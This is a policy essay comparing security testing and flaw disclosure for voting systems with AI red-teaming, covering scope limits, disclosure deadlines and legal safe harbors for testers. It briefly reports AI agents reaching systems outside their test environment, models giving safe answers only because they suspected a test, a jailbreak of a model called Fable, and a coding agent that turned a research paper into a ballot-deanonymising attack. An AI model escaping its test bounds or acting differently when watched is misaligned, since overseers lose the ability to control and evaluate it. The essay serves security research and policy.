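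When organizers must approve each plan in advance, an attack that a team thinks of during the test may go untested. The same team arrived with four approved plans, none of which was to run its own code on the machine. It thought of that only after unlocking the card, then submitted a fifth plan during the test and dropped three of the original four. If the organizers had refused the fifth plan, as they refused two new ones in 2025, the team would not have had permission to use the card it had unlocked.

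### Seeing inside the system

Testers with white-box access can examine a system's internals, such as its source code, while those with black-box access see only its inputs and outputs. In Brazil's 2009 test, participants had no source code, and the winning attack picked up radio signals from the machine's keypad to find out how people voted. In 2012, participants could read the code. One team discovered that the software scrambled the order of the stored votes using a random number generator that started from the time of day, and that the machine printed this time on an official document. An attacker who knew the time could repeat the scrambling and put the votes back in their original order.

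Testers without the source code can sometimes find the same flaws, but it takes them longer. On the last day of the 2017 test, a group of federal police experts extracted the key that Aranha and colleagues had found in the code, by running the machine's startup program on an ordinary computer and inspecting the memory. Aranha and colleagues conclude that the attacks did not require source code. But reading the code had given their team a head start, which mattered a great deal in such a short test.

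In Switzerland, the outside experts who examine the e-voting system for the Federal Chancellery get white-box access. For Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.2.2 Security Audit Report* (2026), engineers spent 15 working days on the system in December 2025. By reading the code, they found that the voting server would carry out many administrative commands without checking who had sent them.

At first the engineers could not use this discovery because a firewall in front of the server stopped all their commands, as it would in a real election. They asked for the firewall to be switched off, and could then block a voting card from the internet without logging in. An attacker might have been able to list every card and block every voter. Orange Cyberdefense rated the risk as low because the engineers had found no way past the firewall, but recommended that the server do its own checks. A hacker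 who faced the firewall and had not read the code would have seen only that their commands were refused.

Swiss Post followed the same idea in the extended testing of its 2026 public test, for which it switched off some network protections (Dauner, 2026, *Ensuring greater security*). Dauner acknowledges that this makes the test less realistic, but it shows what would happen if those protections failed.

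A second white-box examination, in March 2026, found nothing wrong with the voting portal. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) describes one low-risk flaw, on a computer that election staff use to set up the vote. An operator could type a command into a box meant for a network address and the computer would run it, which could get around the rule that two people must work together. Someone attacking the public website would never have found that box. The engineers noticed the flaw while fixing a faulty script during installation.

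White-box testers run out of time too. The December engineers could not assess every component thoroughly. Haines and Pereira (2026) checked only some of the more than 100,000 lines of changes for their *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*. They still found that, in certain elections, an infected computer could submit a particular kind of invalid ballot without the voter being able to tell. Officials would detect the ballot at the count, and Swiss Post already had the underlying problem on its list of things to fix.

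### Are the reasons for limits good ones?

Organizers often limit scope to protect services that people are using. This is a good reason to keep strangers away from a printing company that has other customers, but a weaker reason to restrict attacks on a copy of a voting system, which cannot harm a real election. The Swiss Federal Chancellery banned overload attacks partly because they would have disrupted the test. That is fair, since one participant could have shut out all the others. The Chancellery added that defenses against these attacks could be tested elsewhere, which is an adequate answer as long as somebody does so and publishes the result.

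The Chancellery also argued that a public test cannot realistically simulate attacks that trick people, because staff who know that thousands of hackers are about to try will be unusually careful. Yet *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that professional red teams routinely use phishing and impersonation. The Chancellery's argument therefore justifies excluding these attacks from a public contest, but someone else should still try them.

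Fixed rules also make it easier to compare one test with the next. The rise in confirmed findings in the 2026 Swiss test can't show whether the system got worse, because the conditions had changed. Organizers can avoid this problem by running a standard test and an extended one side by side and reporting the results separately.

Cost is the least convincing reason for withholding source code. The Swiss federal government and cantons contributed 250,000 francs to the 2019 test, which confirmed only minor findings. The researchers who found the critical flaws worked without a contract, and Open Privacy's share of the reward was 2,500 francs. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries and what Swiss Post spent preparing the code for publication, but letting outsiders read the code was still very good value.

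### Scope in AI red-teaming

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it, including its users. The voting equivalent is testing the scanner but not the software that prepares its files or the staff who carry the drives. The criticism is most serious for AI agents, which can send emails or run programs, because the harm may come from a tool the model uses rather than from anything it writes.

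Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public exercises from late 2024, which they consider among the largest of their kind. All three used production models that already had safety training.

The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and TV guide to reveal spoilers. These tasks are sensible for a pilot with members of the public, but a model that does well on them may still help someone write malicious software.

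The second exercise was smaller and more demanding. The organizers chose testers from the 30 best scorers in the first and gave them three days at a cybersecurity conference to attack office software from four owners of AI models. The testers worked through a dedicated interface and looked for six categories of risk. The owners had applied to take part, so the exercise left untested any product whose owner did not apply. A third exercise, with Singapore's government, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

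The limits found in election tests all have counterparts in AI testing:

| Limit | Example in an AI test | What testers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component | They can attack the model but not its tools | A harmful action by a connected program |
| Method | They must write every prompt by hand | An attack that a computer finds after thousands of tries |
| Attacker's position | They act as ordinary users | Commands hidden in a web page, or a dishonest employee |
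| Time | The contest lasts three days | An attack that takes weeks to develop |
| Prior approval | They score only for listed harms | A harm that nobody thought to list |

The last row describes a particular problem for AI, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Kennedy and colleagues cite the complaint that companies' red teams favor the companies' categories over those users might propose. A public exercise with a fixed list of categories can have the same weakness. The second exercise partly made up for this by also asking testers how useful the categories were.

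AI testing also needs a kind of limit that voting tests have not needed. In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their test environment, so scope rules have to restrict the system being tested as well as the testers.

Limits on what testers can see matter as much as limits on what they may attack. AI companies often place filters between the user and the model, much like the firewall in front of the Swiss voting server. If the filter blocks every dangerous request, testers learn that it works on those requests but learn little about what the model would do if someone got past it. They need to test with the filter on to see what users face today, and with it off to see how much the system's safety depends on it. Testing a version of the model without its safety training would also show what the model can do when it does not refuse.

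Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it may notice that a model gave a safe answer only because it misunderstood the request or suspected a test. But the written reasoning may not fully or accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Full white-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Testers with the weights can retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, or search automatically for prompts that defeat them. But weights are much harder to read than source code. Haines and colleagues could point to the line that created the secret exponent, whereas a model's weights contain no single line that shows when it will lie. The Swiss experience applies better to the ordinary code around the model. Reviewers can read the code that filters requests or decides which tools an agent may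 use, and check whether it works as the safety argument requires.

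## When should a flaw be disclosed, and who decides?

People who find a flaw in a voting system have to decide whom to tell and when. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Elections make this harder because the date of the vote is fixed. A 90-day delay that may be harmless for accounting software can mean that people vote on a system whose owner already knows it has a serious flaw.

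Arrangements in Switzerland and the United States differ mainly in who can end the delay:

| Case | Who controls publication | Limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post's voting system, since 2021 | The finder, once Swiss Post has analyzed the report | 90 days for serious flaws |
| Election Security Research Forum, 2023 | Manufacturers and researchers, under agreed rules | No fixed date, but a patch comes first |
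| Report on Georgia's voting machines, 2021 | A federal judge | None |
| US intelligence office's report on voting machines, 2026 | The White House | None |

### Switzerland: a maximum wait

Swiss Post has published the source code of its current system since 2021. Article 12 of the *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* allows anyone to download the code without registering, run it for non-commercial purposes, discuss possible flaws with others and publish what they find. The code's owner may ask finders to report flaws immediately and to hold back publication until a certain date.

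Swiss Post asks finders to delay publication only when a flaw is rated high or critical. According to Swiss Post's *FAQ*, it then needs at most 90 days to analyze the report and check it with others, particularly the cantons. The finder may publish as soon as the analysis is complete, even if the flaw has not been fixed.

The operator has duties too. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022) explains that the operator must disclose any flaw it knows of in the published code, along with what it plans to do about it. Swiss Post also promises to publish every finding it accepts through its bounty program, so a flaw should become public even if the finder takes the money and loses interest.

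Switzerland's rules for disclosing e-voting flaws are looser than its general ones. The national cybersecurity center (NCSC) tells people who report a flaw to discuss it only with the center, the vendor and the system's owner (*Framework conditions and rules*). For e-voting, researchers may share a suspected flaw with anyone they expect to handle it responsibly. That freedom makes sense for cryptography, where one person may notice something odd and need a colleague to work out whether it matters.

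### Private testing in the United States

In September 2023, three American manufacturers let 15 outside researchers test their election equipment for two days at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization in Virginia. IT-ISAC, an association through which technology companies share information about security threats, organized the event. The *Election Security Research Forum FAQ* (2023) describes it as a pilot to help researchers and manufacturers work together under coordinated disclosure. The event took five years to plan, according to IT Brew's *Election security forum brings together vendors, researchers to detect vulnerabilities* (2023).

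An advisory board chose the researchers for their technical experience and their commitment to coordinated disclosure, IT-ISAC reports. All were US nationals who had passed a security check, according to HackerOne's *How Ethical Hackers Are Securing Elections*. They tested scanners, ballot-marking devices and the electronic pollbooks that staff use to check voters in. The devices ran new software that had not yet been used in an election. This was sensible because the manufacturers could fix a flaw before any voter depended on the software, and the public would hear about the flaw after the patch.

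The researchers submitted 21 reports in 48 hours. In *Securing Our Elections Through Vulnerability Testing and Disclosure*, Cohen and Woolslayer list some of the attacks the researchers tried, such as stuffing a ballot box and disabling a scanner, and conclude that the products became more secure. This is plausible, but both work for HackerOne, a bug bounty company that cosponsored the event, and they do not say how many reports the manufacturers confirmed or how many flaws the manufacturers repaired. By comparison, Dauner published the number and severity of confirmed findings within five weeks of the 2026 Swiss test.

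### A sealed report in Georgia

In Georgia, a judge controlled the publication of a report on flaws in the state's voting machines. Voters and an advocacy group had sued the state over its Dominion ballot-marking devices, and the court allowed their expert, J. Alex Halderman, to examine the equipment. In July 2021, Halderman, who had led the attack on Washington's voting website, and Drew Springall of Auburn University described in their report how malicious software could change the votes in the barcode that Georgia's scanners read.

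The court sealed the report. In early 2022 it let Halderman share the findings with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which published an advisory on nine vulnerabilities that June. The public got a redacted version of the report in June 2023, almost two years after Halderman and Springall finished it.

Sealing findings can be reasonable while a manufacturer prepares a repair. In Georgia, though, people working with allies of Donald Trump had already copied the software from an election office in Coffee County in January 2021. According to Free Speech For People's *Background briefing*, Dominion has said that unauthorized distribution of its software would cause "irreparable damage" to election security, and Georgia's chief information officer called such access a "roadmap" for hackers. If they were right, the seal kept the findings from voters while people outside the government could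 use the copied software to look for the same flaws.

### Reports that the government kept to itself

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, produced a report on what it considered significant vulnerabilities in voting machines. By June 2026, White House officials had delayed its release for months, according to *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Reuters' sources said the release was delayed because some officials feared the report would undermine confidence among voters, particularly Republicans, while others thought it did too little to support Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was rigged.

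Neither reason is about allowing time to repair the machines. ODNI officials and outside experts had wanted repairs to begin in late 2025 so that states could finish before the November 2026 midterms.

ODNI also held back a report by Mojave Research, a small security company that spent about six weeks analyzing Dominion equipment from Puerto Rico. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* reports that Mojave found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system and exploited five. Fixes for all of them already existed. Mojave also found passwords written into the software and badly implemented cryptography, but no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses or changed votes.

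Mojave's executives eventually presented the findings at DEF CON, a hacker convention, a few months before the midterms. They said that Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, had told them it planned no changes before November. Liberty replied that it had not received the report. In principle, a county could have installed the missing commercial updates without reading the report, but only the manufacturer could redesign the cryptography.

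In 2025, political appointees asked CISA to acquire a voting machine without the manufacturer's knowledge, hack it and pass the findings to the White House, according to ProPublica's *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency*. CISA was not to alert the manufacturer if it found flaws. The agency's staff said they could not do it, partly because the people with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually stopped asking.

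ProPublica attributes the account to two unnamed former officials. One of them feared that the White House would save the findings and use them to dispute an election result it disliked. Whatever the motive, the request went against the norms in CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting*, which are to help the owner fix a flaw first and then publish it so that others can fix it too. If nobody reports a flaw to the manufacturer, any attacker who finds it can still exploit it.

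### A published flaw that stayed open

Publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed either. The clearest example is a flaw in some Dominion scanners that can reveal the order in which people cast their ballots.

The scanner gives every electronic ballot record a number. If it numbered them in order, anyone who watched the queue could match the fifth voter to the fifth ballot, so the numbers are supposed to look random. In October 2022, a research team that included Halderman and Springall announced that the numbers followed a fixed rule that outsiders could reverse.

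Suppose a scanner numbered ballots by a much simpler rule, starting at 0, adding 7 for each new ballot and keeping only the last digit. The first ten ballots would get the numbers 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6 and 3. The list looks shuffled, but anyone who knows the rule can tell that ballot number 4 came third. Dominion's rule used longer numbers and more scrambling, but it had no secret value to stop someone from working out the order. Brazil's voting machines had a similar weakness in 2012.

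In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Max Springer, an applied mathematician at Princeton with no background in security, describes trying the attack on Georgia's May 2026 primary. He gave the 2022 paper to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, along with each county's list of early voters and its file of cast vote records. The agent cost $20 and never refused or raised concerns. Within a few hours, Springer could recover the order of in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. That came to 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9% of the in-person ballots in those counties.

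The order shows the day each ballot was cast. That alone doesn't reveal how anyone voted, but sometimes only one voter fits a ballot. If only one Democrat from a precinct voted early on a certain day, the only Democratic ballot from that precinct and day must be theirs. Springer could identify about 1% of early in-person voters this way from the two public files.

The agent used check-in records and the scanner's log to match most of the 650 early voters in Heard County to specific ballots and to place the rest within a single swap. Springer reports the same result for 1,860 voters at a busy site in Cherokee County.

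A commenter on Springer's post objected that these matches are guesses. People take different amounts of time to vote, so they may not scan their ballots in the order they checked in, and one person who leaves without scanning can shift every later match by one. Springer cannot test the matches without asking people how they voted. This is a good objection to the claim to have identified every voter at a site, but it doesn't affect the recovered order. Someone who stood near the scanner and noted who used it could match voters to ballots without the check-in list.

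### Why repairs take so long

Dominion wrote a corrected version, 5.17, which the Election Assistance Commission certified in March 2023. Georgia was still using the old software more than three years later.

Some delay is built into the system because a manufacturer that changes its software needs a new federal certificate and, in many states, separate state approval. County staff then have to install and test the new version on each device, which in Georgia means more than 30,000 ballot-marking devices.

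The election calendar leaves little time to update voting machine software. States must send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, and officials program and test their machines around that time. If they changed the software afterwards, they would have to repeat the tests. In a year with a primary, a runoff and a general election, they may have no comfortable time for an update.

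Officials have good reason to avoid late changes, because a hurried security update could cause a worse problem than the flaw it repairs. Lucas County certified the wrong winner after its staff rebuilt a database during early voting.

But this explains only part of Georgia's delay. The new version received federal certification about five months after the researchers published the flaw, and another 38 months passed before the May 2026 primary. In 2023, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, decided to put off the update until after the 2024 presidential election, which still left all of 2025 to install it.

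Without waiting for new software, Georgia officials could have protected voters by replacing the numbers in the cast vote records with truly random ones and reordering the records before releasing them. David Jefferson, a computer scientist who commented on Springer's post, suggests that the system sort the records by the votes on them. Ballots with the same choices would then be grouped together regardless of when people cast them, so there would be no shuffle to reverse.

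Neither remedy can help voters whose records are already public. Even if Georgia installs version 5.17, anyone with a copy of the May file can still recover the order of the ballots in it.

### Publishing early or late

People who favor delay point out that attackers can use a published flaw immediately, while a repair takes months. Springer's experiment strengthens their case. Springer writes that officials used to have some protection even after publication, because a trained programmer needed weeks or months to turn a research paper into working code. AI agents have removed much of that protection.

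But delay is useful only if somebody repairs the flaw in the meantime. The cryptographer Vanessa Teague, who helped find the 2019 flaw in the Swiss system, warned in 2021 that a confidentiality agreement can even reduce the incentive to fix a problem (the thread is reproduced in Swiss Post's *Discussion about responsible disclosure definition*). Publicity may not supply that incentive either, as Georgia shows, but publicity there did at least show officials how to protect the next file they released. A private warning to Dominion would not have reached every county that publishes such files.

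Early publication also lets people avoid a dangerous system. Swiss Post withdrew its system in 2019, and Washington dropped electronic ballot return. But if the news arrives a week before the vote, there may be no alternative left. Voters would learn that the system was unsafe and have to use it anyway, while attackers learned how to exploit it.

Teague's answer depends on when voting starts. If an authority won't use the software for a long time, Teague sees no strong reason to publish at once, but little reason for secrecy apart from public relations. If voting starts in less than 90 days, whoever found the flaw may have a duty to warn people not to use the software, and Teague would refuse to sign a 90-day confidentiality agreement. If voting has already begun, candidates and voters need to know about the flaw but attackers must not find out, and Teague sees no good solution.

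This is more sensible than a single deadline for every flaw. The Swiss rules partly allow for it, because the Federal Chancellery considers it appropriate to publish code about six months before its planned use. If someone reports a critical flaw in the first three months, the 90-day wait will end before the vote. But Switzerland holds national votes up to four times a year, so once a system is in regular use, a 90-day wait will usually include one. Swiss Post could shorten the wait when a vote is near, or at least tell the cantons and the public that a serious report is unresolved.

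### What changes for AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it for every user on the same day. Unlike a voting machine manufacturer, it doesn't need a new certificate or thousands of visits to storerooms to fix a flaw, so it has a weaker case for asking the person who found the flaw to wait several months before disclosing it.

A repair may be partial, because a reworded attack can still get through. If the finder has to keep quiet until the flaw is gone, they might never be able to disclose it. A fixed deadline would work better. When it arrives, the finder could disclose the kind of harm and how often the attack succeeded before and after the repair, but withhold the exact wording if it still works.

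Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, much as Georgia can't recall its ballot records. Delaying disclosure may give companies that run the model time to add their own filters, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the flaw from keeping the old copy. Outside testing is therefore most valuable before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

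A flaw may also affect several companies at once. In June 2026, Amazon researchers flagged a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable. The US government issued a directive that took the model away from the security teams using it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 experts signed a letter of protest, arguing that other leading models had the same issue. According to people familiar with the findings, cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw and that defenders often use to understand and fix it.

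If the letter was right, removing one model did little to stop attackers, who could switch to another. The case also shows why a finder shouldn't have to work out alone which companies to tell. An organization like IT-ISAC could receive the report, test the attack on other developers' models and set one publication date for all the developers. It would need strict security because it would hold a collection of working attacks.

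The AI reporting deadlines that lawmakers and regulators set in 2025 mostly concern incidents. California's SB 53 gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an authority if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on the harm. Both help governments get information quickly. But if an outsider finds a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, neither sets a date after which publishing it is acceptable.

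### Announcing a flaw without the method

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a compromise between secrecy and publication. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They announced that the weaknesses existed but withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their own methods, and the exact dates of discovery.

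The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no company can patch them for everyone. Organizations have to move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. Organizations can make the move without knowing the attack, but they need a reason to hurry, so publishing the warning without the method was a reasonable choice. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

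Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. CyberScoop reported that in July 2026 Anthropic published papers on attacks its AI had found, including one that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK was still under review as a possible standard, so its reviewers needed the details, and it was little used, so attackers had little to exploit. By Teague's reasoning, both decisions were right.

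*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages around the December announcement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption because of private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The joint statement did not come out until Saturday. If it had come out with the first warning, people would have known from the start that the new standards were safe to move to.

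Withholding the method may not work for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Anyone who reads the announcement also learns that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research as well.

It also leaves outsiders with little to check. Without the dates, they can't judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say. The statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Publishing them once the companies themselves have moved to the new standards would not be safe, because slower organizations will still depend on the old cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI could instead let a few independent cryptographers examine the attacks in confidence and publish their opinion of how serious the attacks are.

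## What legal protection do outside testers have?

The hackers in Switzerland, Brazil and Washington were invited. Someone who tests a voting system without an invitation may break either of two American laws. The same laws apply to AI testers, who also face a problem that voting researchers mostly avoid.

### Two laws and an exemption

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Owners can also sue. The law is mainly a risk for people who test somebody else's computer, such as a county's results server. A researcher who buys a used voting machine owns it and doesn't need permission to switch it on.

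The buyer does not own the copyright in the software, though. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally bans bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking mostly of pirated films and music, but the ban also covers software. A researcher who bypasses a password or encryption to read the program on a machine could therefore break this law, even without giving anyone a copy.

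According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. In 2015 the Librarian exempted good-faith security research and expressly included voting machines. The researchers who had requested this exemption included Matt Blaze, who had led California's review of the Sequoia source code, and Steven Bellovin of Columbia University. It took effect immediately for voting machines, in October 2015, and a year later for other devices. It covers people who acquired the device lawfully or have the owner's permission, and who work in a way designed to avoid harm. It offers no defense under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

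### The Voting Village

In July 2017 the hacker convention DEF CON opened its first Voting Village, a room full of voting equipment that anyone at the convention could take apart. The organizers had bought much of it secondhand. On the first day the Danish computer scientist Carsten Schürmann took control of a WinVote machine over its wireless connection, using a Windows flaw that had been public since 2003. A used electronic pollbook still held the records of more than 650,000 voters in Shelby County, Tennessee.

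In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, filed in August 2026, Blaze and Bellovin write that the Village now takes place every year and that the Election Integrity Foundation, which manages it, intends to continue only if the exemption remains in place. The exemption protects both the organizers and the participants from lawsuits under section 1201.

Election officials disliked the Village from the start. Before the 2018 event, the National Association of Secretaries of State objected that most of the machines were no longer in use and that participants had unlimited physical access to them, without the seals, locks and staff that protect a real polling place. Virginia had indeed stopped using the WinVote two years before Schürmann attacked one. The manufacturer ES&S warned that events open to anonymous hackers could help foreign spies.

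The spying argument is weak because a foreign agent can buy a machine as easily as a researcher can. In early 2019, a writer for the bug bounty company Bugcrowd bought one on eBay. That same week, the writer used it to show people at a congressional hearing how easily someone could make an unhacked machine look hacked.

The complaint about testers' physical access is stronger. According to *Critique of Networked Election Systems* (2025), the Village's organizers replied that in most cases an attacker could exploit the flaws under election conditions, through ports and other connections that voters or poll workers can reach. Blaze and Bellovin add that participants have found ways to exploit systems that were in use at the time. These replies answer the complaint for those flaws and machines, but not for an attack that needs a screwdriver and an uninterrupted hour. A report from the Village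 is therefore most useful when it specifies how long the attacker needs and what they have to touch. The test conditions also favor the defense in some ways, since participants usually have no source code and only a few days.

Relations have improved since then. In 2020, ES&S announced the first vulnerability disclosure program by a voting machine manufacturer, and in 2023 it was one of the three companies that took part in the private testing forum. Bugcrowd says good-faith hackers at the forum had a promise of legal protection, called a safe harbor, for publishing what they found if they followed the agreed disclosure rules.

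### Voatz and the limits of ownership

Buying a machine doesn't protect testers when half of the voting system runs on the company's own servers. Voatz, a Boston company, let some overseas voters from West Virginia vote by smartphone in 2018. It ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, but when a University of Michigan student tested the system during that year's election, Voatz reported the activity to West Virginia officials, who passed the report on to the FBI.

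In 2020 Michael Specter, a computer scientist then at MIT, and two colleagues tested Voatz's Android app more cautiously. They took the app apart and wrote their own imitation of the server, so that they never touched the company's computers. They concluded that someone who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote, and that someone who could watch the network traffic might learn how the voter had voted. Voatz objected that they had used an old version of the app and had never connected to the real servers. A month later Trail of Bits, a security company that Voatz had hired and given the source code, confirmed their results and reported 79 findings in total, including theirs. HackerOne ended its relationship with Voatz that month.

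The company's objection left testers with no good option. Voatz would dismiss their results if they didn't connect to the real server, but the FBI might investigate them if they did.

That September, Voatz filed a brief in a Supreme Court case about how much the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers. Voatz was not a party to the case, which concerned Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to search a license plate database. Voatz argued that companies could get the testing they needed from people they had authorized, through bounties and contracts, and that the law should not protect anyone else. Dozens of security researchers and organizations signed an open letter against the brief.

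Voatz had a reasonable point about live elections. A company that sees someone probing its servers while people are voting can't easily tell whether that person is a student, and it should probably alert election officials. But Voatz went much further in its brief, arguing that only authorized research should be lawful. That would let a company decide which questions people may ask about its product, and Voatz did not want the MIT team's questions asked.

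The court ruled for Van Buren in 2021. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It did not decide whether a company's written terms can put part of a computer off limits, or whether the barrier has to be technical. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the act, as CyberScoop notes. This policy helps, but it applies only to federal prosecutors and a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

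Researchers still face legal threats. Blaze and Bellovin wrote that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over voting software research during the past three years, and that software makers had threatened journalists too. Specter's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, also from August 2026, cites a new study of researchers' experiences, which found that the copyright law is still a common worry. Petitioners have a reason to stress the danger, and neither petition names a company. Still, a company can make a threat with a single letter, and a researcher without a lawyer may give up even when the law is on their side.

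### Why AI testers need their accounts

Most people use the leading AI models through an account on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop a tester's work by closing the account, without suing.

| System | Can its maker stop an outside test without going to court? |
|---|---|
| Purchased voting machine | No |
| Voatz | Only the part that needs its servers |
| AI model with downloaded weights | No, though a license may restrict the tester |
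| AI model on the developer's servers | Yes |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. In the one case the paper describes fully, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing work. Midjourney gave no warning or refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Researchers who lose an account may also be unable to do other work that depends on it.

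Longpre and colleagues also observed that researchers liked to test Meta's Llama models, partly because they could download the weights and nobody could revoke their access. This can skew research toward the models that are easiest to test and away from the ones most people use. The evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues, and the team acknowledges that it leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred.

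The proposal has two parts. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure policy. The company treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researchers, the company will make it known that they acted in good faith. The promise covers research on any behavior the usage policy prohibits, such as hate speech, as well as security problems such as stolen passwords. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith, though Meta and Anthropic were under their terms at the time.

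The technical safe harbor protects testers from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it:

- A university or nonprofit approves researchers in advance and gives them access through its own keys. The company can trace each request to that organization, which answers for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.
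- The company keeps control of access but offers a transparent appeal after a suspension, preferably with independent review, and restores the accounts of people who were doing good-faith research.

Advance approval protects a long experiment better than appeals do. A tester who wins an appeal after six weeks may find that the company has changed the model, so the second half of the results no longer matches the first. But approval depends on which organizations the company accepts as partners, and a company could leave out its critics. Appeals are open to people whom no university would sponsor.

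One objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which can be examined afterwards, and doesn't cover anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules. This is convincing for the legal promise, because a court can look at the evidence later, but less so for account access. If a company leaves an account open while someone extracts instructions for a weapon, that person will still have the instructions after a finding of bad faith.

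Neither promise can protect a tester from criminal charges. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason, and only a government can make an exception for testing.

### The Copyright Office's answer

The same movement tried to get an AI version of the exemption that had opened the way for the Voting Village. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a filing by the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, cited researchers' complaints that work on AI trustworthiness lacked the legal protection that security research had. The existing exemption covers security flaws, and a model that gives biased answers may not have a security flaw. The proposed exemption was for research into harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased and sexually explicit ones.

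The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, agreed that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It thought that section 1201 did not apply to most of the techniques but might apply to some prompts. It also believed the academics who said the law was discouraging their work.

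In its refusal, the Copyright Office reasoned that writing a jailbreak prompt or opening a new account does not in itself violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A court could still disagree, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remains a separate risk, especially for someone who opens a new account after a ban. Longpre and colleagues mention that OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper tested OpenAI's model for a copyright lawsuit.

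Perlmutter was right about where the problem lies. The Village needed permission to get past the lock on a machine it already had. That permission wouldn't help a tester whose account has been closed, because the tester can no longer reach the system at all.

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office said in October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption for which it had a petition, except one on medical device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). Voting machine research should therefore stay protected until October 2030. The office sorted the remaining proposals into ten classes, and supporters have until December 7 to send their first comments. Any new exemption would start in October 2027, and none could require a company to reopen an account.

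### Promises in place of a statute

In 2024, the Librarian also urged Congress to take up AI research, but American testers still rely mainly on companies' promises. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report flaws and pays bounties for some reports.

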